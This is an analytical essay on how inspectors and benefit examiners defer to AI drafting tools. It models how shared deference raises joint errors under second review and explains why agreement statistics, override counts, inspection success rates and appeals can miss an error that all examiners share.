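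This shows that the experts moved towards the tool, but not that they adopted its errors, because nobody had an independent set of right answers. Some suggestions may have reminded experts of a topic they would otherwise have overlooked. An earlier stage of the study better illustrates what can go wrong. Two of the experts drew up a list of topics with GPT-4's list in front of them, and mostly merged or deleted its entries. The other two worked from the interviews alone. GPT-4's list lacked five topics that the unaided pair thought important, including civil society advocacy, which covered about 16% of that set of interviews. This is only an anecdote, with two people in each group, but an inspector who edits a drafted list of problems could easily leave the same kind of gap.

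### Examiners who ignore good advice

In several experiments, people made too little use of AI, which looks like the opposite problem. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with it and 74% without it, though GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Even in the mammogram experiment, radiologists gave the wrong rating about one time in five when the correct one was on the screen.

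So the same people can rely on a tool both too much and too little. An examiner who ignores half of all drafts, regardless of quality, loses much of the tool's benefit and still signs off on half of its mistakes. A test should therefore also record how often examiners overrule correct drafts. A campaign to make staff more sceptical might increase how often they overrule correct drafts without reducing the errors they adopt.

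An average can also hide differences in when examiners rely on the tool. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people responded too little to AI predictions overall but put in less effort when the AI was confident. If examiners behave this way, the errors they are most likely to miss may be those the tool presents with high confidence. An office can check for this by splitting its results by the confidence the tool displayed.

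The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as statistically independent. This mistake can make people overconfident when a tool's output matches their judgment, even if they otherwise give the tool too little weight. Suppose an examiner finds a smudged entry hard to read but thinks it is probably valid, and the tool's draft also treats it as valid. If the smudge made the entry hard for the tool to read too, the match adds little evidence, and an examiner who counts it as a separate opinion will feel much surer than the page justifies.

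Spiro's failure to detect any transfer from AI models to forecasters on Metaculus belongs with this contrary evidence, and his method is worth borrowing. He used a regression to separate movement towards the AI's answer from movement towards the truth:

change in forecast = *a* + *b* × (outcome − old forecast) + *c* × (AI forecast − old forecast)

Here *c* measures the pull of the AI's forecast, where 0 means no pull and 1 means moving all the way to that forecast. Spiro estimated *c* at 0.023, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.027 to 0.073, so the data are consistent with no influence or with a pull of about 7% of the distance. He calculates that reliably detecting an effect as small as his estimate would take about 500 questions, but he had only 179.

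He also used the median forecast on each question, which barely changes if only a minority of forecasters copy an AI. An inspectorate has each examiner's findings, so it can measure copying by individuals. If its examiners score risk on a scale and it learns the true outcomes, it could run the same regression for each examiner, using the scores they gave before and after seeing the tool's score.

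### Which results carry over to inspectors

The safest conclusion is that wrong advice from a tool can change what trained professionals decide. This happened with the least experienced radiologists, when compared with their own unaided readings, and with fingerprint examiners in live casework. Until an inspectorate has measured how often its examiners adopt the tool's errors, it has good reason to assume that they sometimes do.

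The sizes of the effects in these experiments don't carry over to real work. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than a tool in use would get wrong, and the readers' answers had no consequences. The high error rate might have made readers more suspicious than they would be at work, and the lack of consequences might have made them more careless, so it isn't clear whether the figures are too high or too low. The teachers had an easy task with no deadline. Goulas and colleagues note that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could make people rely more on the AI or more on their own judgement.

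Relying on senior or well-trained staff to catch the tool's errors would be a gamble. Among the teachers, the effect of the AI label did not vary significantly with years in the job. It was clearest among those who were younger, held higher degrees or felt confident with technology, although some of the differences between groups could be chance. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI. Those who received suggestions with planted errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound ones. (Without an untrained group, nobody can tell how much the training helped.)

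The medical results probably apply better to desk reviewers than to inspectors on site. A radiologist and an AI tool look at the same image, much as a benefits examiner and a drafting tool read the same file. An inspector in a care home can also open the medicine cupboard and talk to the night nurse. In the 2026 radiology experiment by Agarwal and Moehring's team, patient information that the AI lacked improved performance. This gives some reason to hope that a visit protects against a bad draft, but it can't if the inspector relies on that draft to decide what to check. Public officials have taken part in similar experiments, starting with those that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc published in 2023, and these deserve more weight than any figure from a hospital.

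The care-home office would still need to run its own test, which can be small if the fault is serious. It could take old files whose correct findings it has since established, and give each of its ten examiners 25 of them, five with struck-out entries. Each examiner would see drafts on a random half of the files. That makes fifty readings of struck-out files, about 25 with the draft and 25 without. If examiners behave as imagined, about twenty of the readings with the draft will be wrong and one or two of those without, a difference clear enough to need no statistical analysis. If the counts are eight and four, chance could easily explain the difference, and the office would need several times as many readings to know whether the draft had an effect.

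## Calculating how many errors survive a second review

Once an office knows how often its examiners defer to the tool, it can estimate how many wrong findings would get past a second reviewer. A simple model is enough for yes-or-no findings. The tool gives the wrong answer in a share *t* of cases. An examiner defers to it with probability *d*, and otherwise decides alone and errs at rate *h*. Two examiners who look at the same case share only the tool's answer. Whether one defers, or errs when deciding alone, is independent of whether the other does.

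This idea predates AI tools. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, list the assumption that each voter sides with an "opinion leader" with some fixed probability and otherwise chooses independently. Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues (2024), in *To Lead or to be Led*, trace their version to Boland, Proschan and Tong. Here the tool is the opinion leader, and *d* is the proportion of otherwise correct findings that a wrong draft turns into errors, which was 79% in the care-home office.

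Suppose that *t* is 5%, *h* is 15% and *d* is 80%. These values are invented. The unaided examiners are worse than those in the care-home office, who erred on 6% of files, so the tool has more to offer here and the case against it is harder to make. An examiner's chance of error depends on whether the tool is right:

- when the tool is wrong: *d* + (1 − *d*)*h* = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 83%
- when the tool is right: (1 − *d*)*h* = 0.2 × 0.15 = 3%

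Weighting the two error rates by 5% and 95% gives an overall error rate of 7%. Squaring the two rates before weighting them gives how often two examiners are both wrong: 0.05 × 0.83² + 0.95 × 0.03² = 3.5%. Cubing them instead gives how often three examiners are all wrong.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One examiner is wrong | 15% | 7% |
| Two examiners are both wrong | 2.25% | 3.5% |
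| Three examiners are all wrong | 0.34% | 2.9% |
| Two examiners agree | 74.5% | 93% |

In a thousand cases, a first examiner who has the AI tool's draft makes 70 errors instead of 150. But a second reviewer who also has the draft notices only half of the errors, while an unaided reviewer would notice 85%. About 35 errors get through, compared with 22 or 23 when neither person has the draft, and 34 of the 35 are on cases that the tool got wrong.

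Most of the rise in agreement comes from examiners making fewer errors. Two independent examiners who each erred on 7% of cases would agree on 87%. But when two examiners agree, they are now wrong 3.8% of the time, up from 3.0%.

These results don't mean that the office should switch the tool off, because they depend on every case getting a second reviewer and somebody settling every disagreement correctly. If the office sends a random share of its cases to second review, using the tool leaves fewer errors overall unless that share is above about 86%. With one case in ten reviewed, 67 errors per thousand remain with the tool and 137 without it.

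The result also depends on the arbitrator. If the arbitrator is a third examiner who works like the other two, the procedure amounts to a majority vote of three, and the tool lowers the share of wrong findings from 6.1% to 4.9%. With a majority vote of five, the tool again increases errors, from 2.7% to 4.8%. So the model predicts harm mainly where an office relies on several layers of review to get its error rate very low.

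### Error correlation and Kish's formula

The error correlation measures how much two examiners' mistakes overlap. If both have error rate *e* and their errors are independent, they will both be wrong in *e*² of cases. The correlation is the difference between the actual rate at which both are wrong and *e*², divided by the largest value that difference could take, *e* − *e*². Here that is (3.53% − 0.49%) / (7% − 0.49%), or about 0.47, on a scale where 0 means independent errors and 1 means errors on exactly the same cases.

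The statistician Leslie Kish dealt with a similar problem in surveys that sample people in clusters. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the extreme case, in which all the patients in a medical practice are identical and there is no point in measuring more than one. Kish's formula converts a number of correlated measurements into the number of independent measurements that would provide the same information.

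To derive it for examiners, score each one 1 for a wrong finding and 0 for a right one, and look at how much the average score of *n* examiners varies from case to case. Call the variance of a single score *s*². The variance of the total is *n* lots of *s*², one for each examiner, plus *rs*² for each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs, where *r* is the error correlation. Dividing by *n*² turns the total into an average:

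variance of the average = (*s*² / *n*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

With *m* independent examiners, the variance would be *s*² / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of reviewers:

*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

Ten examiners with an error correlation of 0.47 therefore count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.47), or about 1.9, independent examiners. A hundred would count as about 2.1, and no number of examiners can count as more than 1/*r*, also about 2.1. Even a weak correlation sets a low limit. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a committee of a thousand whose votes have a correlation of 0.1, which is worth no more than ten independent voters. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) had already described a similar equivalence for numerical estimates.

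The formula assumes that every pair of examiners is about equally correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to a panel of nine AI models and got 2.18 effective votes, while a method without that assumption gave 2.16. The two methods are unlikely to agree as closely for an office where half the staff avoid the tool.

The figure of 1.9 refers to examiners who each err on 7% of cases. Comparing it with ten unaided examiners who err on 15% therefore doesn't show that the office has lost eight people.

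The effective number of examiners describes how much their votes vary, which doesn't determine how often all of them are wrong. Suppose that in another office all ten examiners copy one randomly chosen colleague on 47% of cases and work independently on the rest. If each errs on 7% of cases, the error correlation is 0.47 and the effective number is 1.9, the same as in the office with the tool. But all ten are wrong on 3.3% of cases, compared with 0.8% in the office with the tool.

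*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) uses a different effective number, based on joint failure. It is the number of independent observers, each as accurate as the actual examiners, who would all be wrong as often as the actual group. By that measure, three examiners who share the tool count as 1.3, compared with 1.6 by Kish's formula. The joint-failure measure suits second review better because an error survives only if every examiner makes it.

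### How much deference is too much

Two examiners can both be wrong in three ways: both deferred to a bad draft, one deferred and the other made the same mistake alone, or both erred on their own. The table shows these routes separately, with the tool still wrong on 5% of cases.

| Deference | One examiner wrong | Both wrong: both deferred | Both wrong: one deferred | Both wrong: neither deferred | Both wrong: total |
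| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 2.25% | 2.25% |
| 26% | 12.4% | 0.34% | 0.29% | 1.23% | 1.86% |
| 52% | 9.8% | 1.35% | 0.37% | 0.52% | 2.24% |
| 80% | 7% | 3.20% | 0.24% | 0.09% | 3.53% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

A little deference helps. At first it removes many of the cases where both examiners would have erred alone, while the two of them seldom defer on the same bad draft. That last risk grows with the square of *d*, so it soon takes over. Double errors are fewest when deference is about 26%, and they exceed the unaided level once it passes about 52%. The general formula for the break-even level is

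*d* = 2*h*(*h* − *t*) / (*h*² − 2*ht* + *t*)

The break-even level of deference depends heavily on how good the unaided examiners are. In the care-home office, with *h* at 6% and *t* at 5%, it is only 2.5%, because the tool was barely better than the examiners and two unaided examiners would seldom both have been wrong. Adding reviewers also lowers the break-even level. With three examiners in the 15% office, cases where all three are wrong are fewest at about 11% deference and exceed the unaided rate above about 21%.

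Under majority voting, once deference passes 41%, more than half of the examiners can be expected to go wrong whenever the tool does, so enlarging the committee pushes its error rate towards the tool's 5% instead of zero. Karge and colleagues derive a general formula for how much influence an opinion leader can have before this happens, and it gives the same 41% threshold for examiners who err on 15% of cases when working alone. *Odds Law* similarly shows that shared causes keep a committee's error rate above some minimum, however large the committee, only if they can make its members more likely to be wrong than right.

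The two examiners need not defer equally. If the first defers 80% of the time and the second never sees the draft, both are wrong on 7% × 15%, or about 1%, of cases, which is less than half the unaided figure. However, more cases need arbitration, because the examiners disagree on 20% of them, compared with 7% when both have the draft.

### When a better tool removes the problem

With deference held at 80%, a more accurate tool eventually brings double errors below the unaided 2.25%.

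| Tool's error rate | One examiner wrong | Both wrong | Deference at which double errors exceed the unaided level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 3.8% | 0.8% | Never |
| 2% | 4.6% | 1.5% | Never |
| 3% | 5.4% | 2.2% | 83% |
| 5% | 7% | 3.5% | 52% |
| 10% | 11% | 7% | 16% |

If both examiners defer completely, they are both wrong exactly as often as the tool is. Unaided, they are both wrong in *h*² of cases, here 2.25%. A tool with an error rate below *h*² therefore can't increase double errors, however much either examiner defers. Erring less often than a single examiner isn't enough to guarantee this. For three examiners the limit is *h*³, or 0.34%, which is a very demanding standard for a drafting tool.

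The table also holds deference fixed, but examiners may well defer more to a tool that has earned their trust. Cato and Inoue (2023) argue in *Are good leaders truly good?* that Condorcet's theorem can fail when an opinion leader is reliable, because the leader's presence can correlate the voters' beliefs. The model can produce a similar effect. Suppose an update cuts the tool's error rate from 5% to 3%, and deference rises from 50% to 95% as a result. Each examiner's error rate falls from 10% to 3.6%, but the rate at which both examiners err rises from 2.2% to 2.8%.

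### If unaided examiners already err together

Some cases are hard for everybody, so the assumption most likely to mislead is that unaided examiners err independently. Beaumaster and Schrater studied three large collections of human judgements, in which people labelled images, identified emotions in video clips or forecast events. Three people were all wrong 39 times as often on the images as they would have been if their errors were independent, and 2.7 times as often on each of the other two tasks. Kohli estimates that ten people who judged how pairs of sentences relate were equivalent to only four to six independent annotators.

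Suppose that one case in ten is hard, and that unaided examiners err on 60% of the hard cases and 10% of the rest. Their average error rate is still 15%, but two unaided examiners are now both wrong on 4.5% of cases, twice as many as before. The correlation between their errors is then 0.18, within the range Spiro gives as typical of human forecasters.

With the tool and 80% deference, double errors come to 3.6% if the tool's mistakes are unrelated to difficulty, and 4.3% if all of them are on hard cases. Either way, the tool reduces double errors, which reverses the earlier conclusion, though triple errors still rise from 2.25% to 2.9% or 3.9%. The drop in double errors fits what He and colleagues found among medical trainees. In their second experiment, trainees who had used the AI in an earlier round of diagnoses also made fewer common errors once they worked without it. The model leaves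 out this kind of learning.

Colleagues can also influence one another without any tool. In the forecasting data, pairs on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. Pairs who had only received the same training showed no such excess. People may not have joined teams at random, so this only suggests that teammates influenced each other.

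An office can't identify deference from the error correlation alone. In an office with no tool, every examiner might have an 83% chance of misreading one kind of file that makes up 5% of the total, and a 3% chance of error on the rest. Its findings would show exactly the same pattern of errors and agreement as those of the office with the tool. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) makes the related point that copying and shared private errors can be indistinguishable in a record of two people's public answers. An office can tell them apart with a dependence register that includes examiners' first findings.

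### Obvious errors and errors in one group

The calculation so far assumes that examiners defer equally to good and bad drafts, but in practice they may notice when a draft is absurd. Suppose that half of the tool's errors are obvious and only 20% of examiners defer to those, while deference stays at 80% for subtle errors and correct drafts. Double errors then fall to 2.1%, slightly below the unaided level of 2.25%. More than four-fifths of them come from the subtle errors.

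An office that knew only that examiners defer to wrong drafts 50% of the time on average would have calculated 1.7%, which is too low. Two examiners are most likely to both miss an error that nearly everybody misses, and the average doesn't show those errors.

The tool's errors may also be concentrated in one group, such as benefit claimants with foreign documents. If that group makes up 10% of cases and has all of the errors, the tool is wrong on half of the group's cases. The overall figures don't change, but two examiners are both wrong on 34% of cases within the group and about 0.1% of cases outside it.

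Statistical adjustment can hide the correlation between examiners' errors. In the care-home office, each examiner who gets a file with a struck-out entry has an 80% chance of signing the bad draft, regardless of what a colleague would do. An analyst who calculated the error correlation separately for files with and without struck-out entries would find none in either set, and might report that the examiners err independently. But two examiners in a row would still sign the bad draft in 64% of the files with struck-out entries.

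### Putting in an office's own figures

The model doesn't show whether any real agency has this problem. Public accounts of the FDA's Elsa and the IRS's selection tools don't give values for *t*, *h* or *d*, and plausible guesses could put an agency on either side of the break-even level.

An office that has run its own test may need only rough figures. Suppose the care-home office finds that examiners signed 20 of 25 wrong drafts. The true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 61% to 91%, which puts double errors between 1.9% and 4.2% of files. Even the low end is well above the 0.36% expected from unaided examiners if they err independently, so a larger test of deference would not change the conclusion.

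A more important uncertainty is whether unaided examiners err independently. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, both examiners would be wrong on about 2.1% of files, and the tool might be doing little harm. To find out, the office could have pairs of examiners read the same files without drafts and count how often both are wrong.

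## Checking which existing controls would notice

Besides using second review, the manager of the imagined care-home office compares examiners with one another, counts how often they overrule the tool, tracks how many inspections turn up a fault and reads the complaints. Each of these controls compares a finding with something else, and it can expose a shared error only if the other source doesn't contain the same error. Offices mostly adopted such controls to catch careless or biased individuals, and the controls still do that well.

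### Second review and agreement statistics

A second reviewer usually receives a finished finding, signed by the first examiner, and can check it quickly by asking whether the conclusion follows from the reasons. If the draft lists a struck-out entry as valid and the finding treats it as valid, the conclusion still follows. To notice the error, the reviewer has to open the medication record itself, and may still read it with the draft in mind. Second review does catch faults that are visible in the finding, such as a wrong rule, and one-off slips that a second person is unlikely to repeat.

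The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (2022) suggests that an agency with enough staff to review only a small sample of decisions could use AI tools to evaluate all of them. But if the reviewing tool runs on the same model as the drafting tool, it may misread a struck-out entry the same way, and a check of all thousand files could miss the same forty errors.

Agreement statistics measure how often examiners reach the same finding on the same file. Cohen's kappa, a common one, adjusts for chance agreement, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It doesn't adjust for agreement that comes from sharing a tool. In the office from the previous section, the tool was wrong on 5% of cases and examiners deferred to it 80% of the time. If half of the office's cases are truly in order and errors go equally in both directions, kappa would be 0.49 without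 the tool and 0.86 with it, even though the findings that two examiners agreed on would be wrong slightly more often with the tool.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how shared suggestions affect agreement among real people. They hired 410 crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, to label excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston. The main experiment used 200 New York excerpts about health and vaccination during the pandemic, with 20 possible labels such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by the language model GPT-4, either as a line of text, as the same line with a note that it came from AI, or as options already highlighted on the screen. Another group saw plain-text suggestions from Meta's Llama 3.1.

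The researchers then calculated what share of the model's suggested labels the workers had also chosen.

| Workers who had to choose the label | Unaided (compared with GPT-4's suggestions) | Shown GPT-4's suggestions | Shown Llama's suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% | 65% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% | 53% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% | 30% |

Agreement among all five workers was highest, at 38%, with the highlighted options. Schroeder and colleagues point out that giving several people the same suggestions inherently raises the usual agreement statistics. A researcher who normally takes high agreement as a sign of reliable labels would therefore need another reason to think the model's suggestions were right.

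Two other common checks gave no warning. People with suggestions worked more slowly on average, partly because they had an extra question to answer, so a manager watching for suspiciously quick decisions would have noticed nothing. The researchers had also mixed in test questions with agreed answers. Workers failed 11.6% of these, with no significant difference between people with and without suggestions. But the researchers had picked questions on which nearly everyone in an earlier group agreed, so they tested whether people understood the task, not whether they would resist a doubtful suggestion. An office could make the same mistake with known-answer cases, which are test cases with an established correct finding, placed unannounced in ordinary work. If all of them are easy, examiners who defer heavily to the tool may still pass.

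The participants were crowdworkers doing a deliberately ambiguous task, and specialists might keep their own answers more often. The experiment also did not establish how many of the adopted labels were wrong, since reasonable people could disagree about most of them. For an inspectorate, the experiment is better evidence about agreement statistics than about how often its own examiners would defer.

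Agreement statistics still help find a vaguely worded standard or an examiner who has misunderstood one. They can also reveal a shared error if some examiners haven't seen the draft, because those examiners will disagree with the rest.

### Accuracy measured against past decisions

An office often checks its tool's accuracy by comparing the tool's answers with findings that examiners have already signed. If those examiners had the tool's drafts when they made their findings, the check partly compares the tool's output with itself.

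Schroeder and colleagues measured the effect with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model adds wrong labels or misses correct ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the majority choices of unaided workers and 0.79 against those of workers who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama's score likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79. Each model's labels were identical in both comparisons, so the whole improvement came from the change in the workers' answers.

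The unaided workers' majority labels aren't a reliable standard either, since those workers often disagreed and GPT-4 may have been right in some of the cases where it lost points. Its score of 0.47 may therefore be too low, but 0.79 is no better an estimate, because GPT-4 helped produce the labels it was scored against. Llama also got a flattering score, 0.62, when GPT-4's labels served as the correct answers.

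The suggestions also changed how the community appeared in the data. The label for people who based their vaccine decision on data won a majority on 4 excerpts when annotators worked unaided, and on 19 when they had seen GPT-4's suggestions. In the same way, an inspectorate that publishes a list of the most common failings in care homes could easily be reporting the failings its tool tends to suggest.

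The care-home office can use its old findings to estimate the possible distortion. Suppose again that the tool's only wrong drafts are the fifty on files with struck-out entries, so its true accuracy is 95%. Examiners overruled ten of those drafts and wrongly overruled five correct ones, so the signed findings differ from the drafts on 15 files. Measured against the signed findings, the tool appears 98.5% accurate overall and 80% accurate on the files with struck-out entries, although all fifty of those drafts were wrong.

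If a supplier now offered the office a perfect tool, that tool would disagree with all 45 wrong findings in the archive, so it would score 95.5%, three points below the tool it should replace.

Past decisions are a fair test if someone worked out the right answers without the tool. Findings from before examiners had the tool come closer to meeting this condition than later ones, though they include mistakes that examiners made without it.

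### Unanimous findings

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows mathematically that unanimity can be a reason to worry more about a case, although most managers would stop worrying if ten examiners all gave the same answer. One example assumes that half of the suspects in police line-ups are guilty. In a fair line-up, each witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. But one line-up in a hundred is biased, perhaps because the suspect is the only tall man in it, and then each witness picks him 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty.

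If three witnesses all identify the suspect, he is about 94% likely to be guilty, which is the highest the probability gets. With ten witnesses, it falls to about 59%. Ten witnesses at a fair line-up would all recognise a guilty man only about once in 700 times, so a biased line-up is the more likely explanation for their agreement. Even if one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which a court acquitted a defendant if its judges unanimously condemned him to death.

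Something similar could happen in the care-home office on a difficult question, such as whether a home has enough staff at night. Suppose half of the homes do, and unaided examiners judge this correctly 70% of the time. On one file in ten, the tool produces a stock "adequate" draft regardless of the facts, and each examiner signs it 90% of the time. On the other files, the examiners judge independently.

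| Examiners who say "adequate" | Chance that staffing is adequate |
| --- | --- |
| 1 of 1 | 67% |
| 3 of 3 | 80% |
| 10 of 10 | 63% |
| 9 of 10 | 79% |

One dissenting examiner makes the finding more believable, because a split is more typical of ten people who are thinking for themselves.

The effect depends on the question being hard. In the office from the previous section, examiners usually agree whether the tool is right or wrong, so each extra examiner who agrees is still mildly reassuring. A finding is wrong 7% of the time if one examiner signs it and 2.4% of the time if five do so unanimously. (Five independent examiners with the same individual error rate would be unanimously wrong about twice in every million unanimous findings.)

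To judge whether an agreement rate is suspicious, a manager needs to know how often examiners would agree on the same kind of question without the AI tool. Ninety per cent agreement is unremarkable when the question is whether a certificate has expired, but it might deserve a closer look when the question is whether residents are treated with dignity.

The calculation also assumes that the stock draft is right half the time. If four in five of the homes that receive it really have enough staff, the chance that staffing is adequate falls towards 80%, instead of 50%, as more examiners agree.

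### Comparison with peers and override counts

Many offices chart each examiner's results against the office average and look into anyone far from it. This works for finding examiners who are unusually harsh or careless, provided that all examiners get similar cases. But an error that shifts everyone's results also shifts the average, so this comparison can miss it.

It may also draw attention to the wrong person. Suppose each of the ten examiners has 100 files, 20 of which are faulty, including all five with struck-out entries. A typical examiner overrules the draft on only one of those five and so reports 16 faulty files. A colleague who always opens the record reports all 20, which is 25% more, so she looks too strict on the chart. If the manager asks her to match the others' rate, the office will lose its best source of information about the tool.

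Peer comparison can still reveal a shared error if some examiners use a different version of the tool or don't use it at all. The office needs its dependence register to sort the examiners into groups, and it needs to know that the groups handle similar files.

Override counts compare the signed finding with the draft. The count would fall if the tool improved, but also if examiners stopped checking, so managers may mistake less checking for a better tool. In the imagined office, 5% of the drafts are wrong, but examiners override only 1.5% of all drafts, a rate that could make the tool look excellent.

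The count is much more useful when the overrides are sorted by kind of file. Ten of the fifteen overrides are on files with struck-out entries, where the override rate is 20%, compared with about 0.5% on everything else. A reviewer can see this nearly fortyfold difference without knowing the right answer for any of the files. If examiners also give a short reason for each override, someone reading the ten notes about struck-out entries should find the fault within an hour.

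Override counts can reveal an error only if at least a few examiners overrule the tool. If examiners had overruled only one in fifty of the bad drafts, there would have been a single note, and the rate on struck-out files would have looked much like chance. Override counts are therefore least likely to reveal the errors that examiners accept most consistently.

### Success rates of inspections

When a tool chooses which cases to inspect, offices often judge it by its success rate, the share of inspections that confirm a violation. Suppose a tool flags 1,000 of 10,000 cases and inspectors confirm violations in 400 of the flagged cases. This 40% success rate may be far better than inspectors managed when they chose cases themselves.

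But suppose there are another 200 violations at 500 small family-run homes that the tool always ranks as low-risk. Nobody inspects these homes, so the office misses at least a third of all violations, and all its figures would be the same if the small homes had no violations. This is selective observation, in which the office learns the truth only about the cases the tool chose.

Inspecting the missed small homes may uncover more violations than inspecting some of the homes on the list. If inspectors confirm violations in 60% of the higher-ranked half of the flagged homes and 20% of the lower half, replacing the lower half with the small homes would raise the number of confirmed violations from 400 to 500 with the same number of inspections. The office can't tell this from its results so far.

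A success rate can also rise while the office finds fewer violations. If budget cuts limited it to inspecting the 500 highest-ranked cases, its success rate would rise from 40% to 60%, but it would find 300 violations instead of 400.

Success rates do expose false alarms, provided inspectors judge the homes for themselves. If an update makes the tool flag well-run homes, inspectors will find nothing wrong there and the rate will fall. But if inspectors arrive with the tool's draft list of problems and adopt some of its mistakes, part of the 40% consists of errors that inspectors have signed off on, and the rate may hold steady as the tool gets worse.

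The same limit applies to the advice of the Treasury's inspector general that the IRS use the results of tax examinations to refine its selection models. The IRS can use those results to identify returns that the models wrongly selected, but not bad returns that no model selected. To find those, it would need another source of evidence, such as examinations of randomly chosen returns.

### Appeals and complaints

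Appeals and complaints are the ordinary controls most likely to expose a shared error, because the people who make them often have evidence that neither the tool nor the examiners have seen. But they can expose an error only if it hurts somebody who knows about it and can object. A care home will protest if the office wrongly accuses it, but the fault in the imagined office causes it to clear homes wrongly. A wrongly cleared home has no reason to complain, and a resident who received the wrong dose may not know that an inspector ever looked at the record.

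Who appeals also depends on factors that have little to do with whether the decision was right. In *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, a draft report for a federal body that advises US agencies on procedure, Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021) point out that detention affects how likely an immigrant is to appeal, however flawed the original order. Other people lack the money or know-how to appeal. A benefits tool that made most of its mistakes on claims from people without lawyers might therefore lead to very few appeals.

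The US Board of Veterans' Appeals shows how much an internal quality score can differ from an outside court's conclusions. The Board hears veterans' appeals of VA benefits decisions, and veterans who lose there can go to a separate court, the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims. For years, a team of the Board's best attorneys reviewed a random 5% of draft decisions and wrote to the judge if they found an error. The Board used their results to publish an "accuracy rate", which stayed between 91% and 95% for over a decade, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019).

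Because the Board picked drafts for review at random, researchers could compare them with the rest, as in an experiment. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) did so with nearly 600,000 cases and found that the reviews had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues conclude in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* that the Board used the programme to placate Congress with an appearance of accuracy. David Ames, the lead author, had run the Board's quality review office.

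Two of the researchers reported further results in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article published by Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR. On the same decisions, the review team identified defective reasoning one-sixth as often as the court did. The court reversed or sent back three-quarters of the appealed decisions that the team had passed as free of errors.

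Even without an AI tool, the Board's reviewers used the Board's own definition of an error, which was narrower than the court's. Curda (2023) testified for GAO in November 2023, in *VA Disability Benefits*, that reviewers looked only for errors the Board considered "undebatable", and that most of the team had to agree before they could report one. The accuracy rate for appeals under the Board's newer procedure was 91.9% in the 2022 fiscal year. Over the four years to 2022, the court sent back, at least in part, more than 80% of the Board decisions that veterans appealed. It still returns about 80% of the decisions it reviews, according to the law firm CCK Law.

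Veterans and their lawyers choose which decisions to appeal, and they presumably choose the weaker ones. The two percentages therefore describe different sets of cases, and the 20% figure does not measure the Board's overall accuracy. The comparison on the same decisions avoids this problem and is better evidence that the internal score was too high.

The court's rulings are also an imperfect measure of error. Ridgway and Ames (2018), in *Misunderstanding Chenery and the Problem of Reasons-or-Bases Review*, criticise the court for sending most cases back because the Board hadn't fully explained its decision, without deciding whether that decision was wrong. They describe a study of 225 issues the court returned in early 2011, of which only 32 (14%) led to an award on evidence already in the file. Rulings also varied widely between judges. In 2016, one judge upheld the Board on 52% of issues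 and another on less than 20%.

An office in the Board's position should treat a gap of this size as a reason to investigate, but not as an estimate of how many findings are wrong. The reasons for the court's decisions are more informative than the total. If the Board's judges all started using a drafting tool that overlooked one type of medical evidence, the court would probably return more cases for that reason, though perhaps not until a year or more later. In 2023, Board officials told GAO that they recorded the reasons but hadn't analysed the underlying causes, so they might well have missed such a rise.

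GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), the web page for the same testimony, records the changes the Board has made since then, up to July 2025. The Board now calls the accuracy rate the "quality assurance rate" and also tracks how often its judges accept the reviewers' corrections. Officials say the judges usually accept them. Like a low override count, a high acceptance rate could mean that the corrections are sound or that judges don't contest them.

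GAO also wanted the Board to study whether its judges decide cases consistently. The Board refused, saying that judges must be independent and that some variation is proper. GAO replied that it only wanted the Board to look for systematic inconsistencies, so that the Board could target training. Such a study would be worthwhile, since it could find a misunderstanding that only some judges have. It would not find one that every judge shares, because a shared misunderstanding wouldn't make their decisions inconsistent.

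### Constant skew and sudden drift

A shared error is easier to notice if it starts while somebody is watching. In the care-home office, 200 of the thousand files are actually faulty. If the tool has misread struck-out entries since it arrived, examiners report only about 160 of them every year (ignoring their other mistakes). This constant skew leaves the chart flat, with no month in which anything seems to have gone wrong.

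The only abrupt change in the figures came when the office began using the tool and the yearly total fell from about 200 to 160. A manager could easily conclude that the homes had improved or that there were fewer false accusations. The office may have changed its forms and retrained its staff at the same time, which would make the cause hard to isolate.

Suppose instead that the tool read struck-out entries correctly until an update in June. Peer comparison still misses the error, because all ten examiners' results change at once, but a chart that compares the whole office with its own past may show a drop. Sharing one tool hides a constant skew but makes this change easier to see, because ten people seldom change their habits in the same week without a reason.

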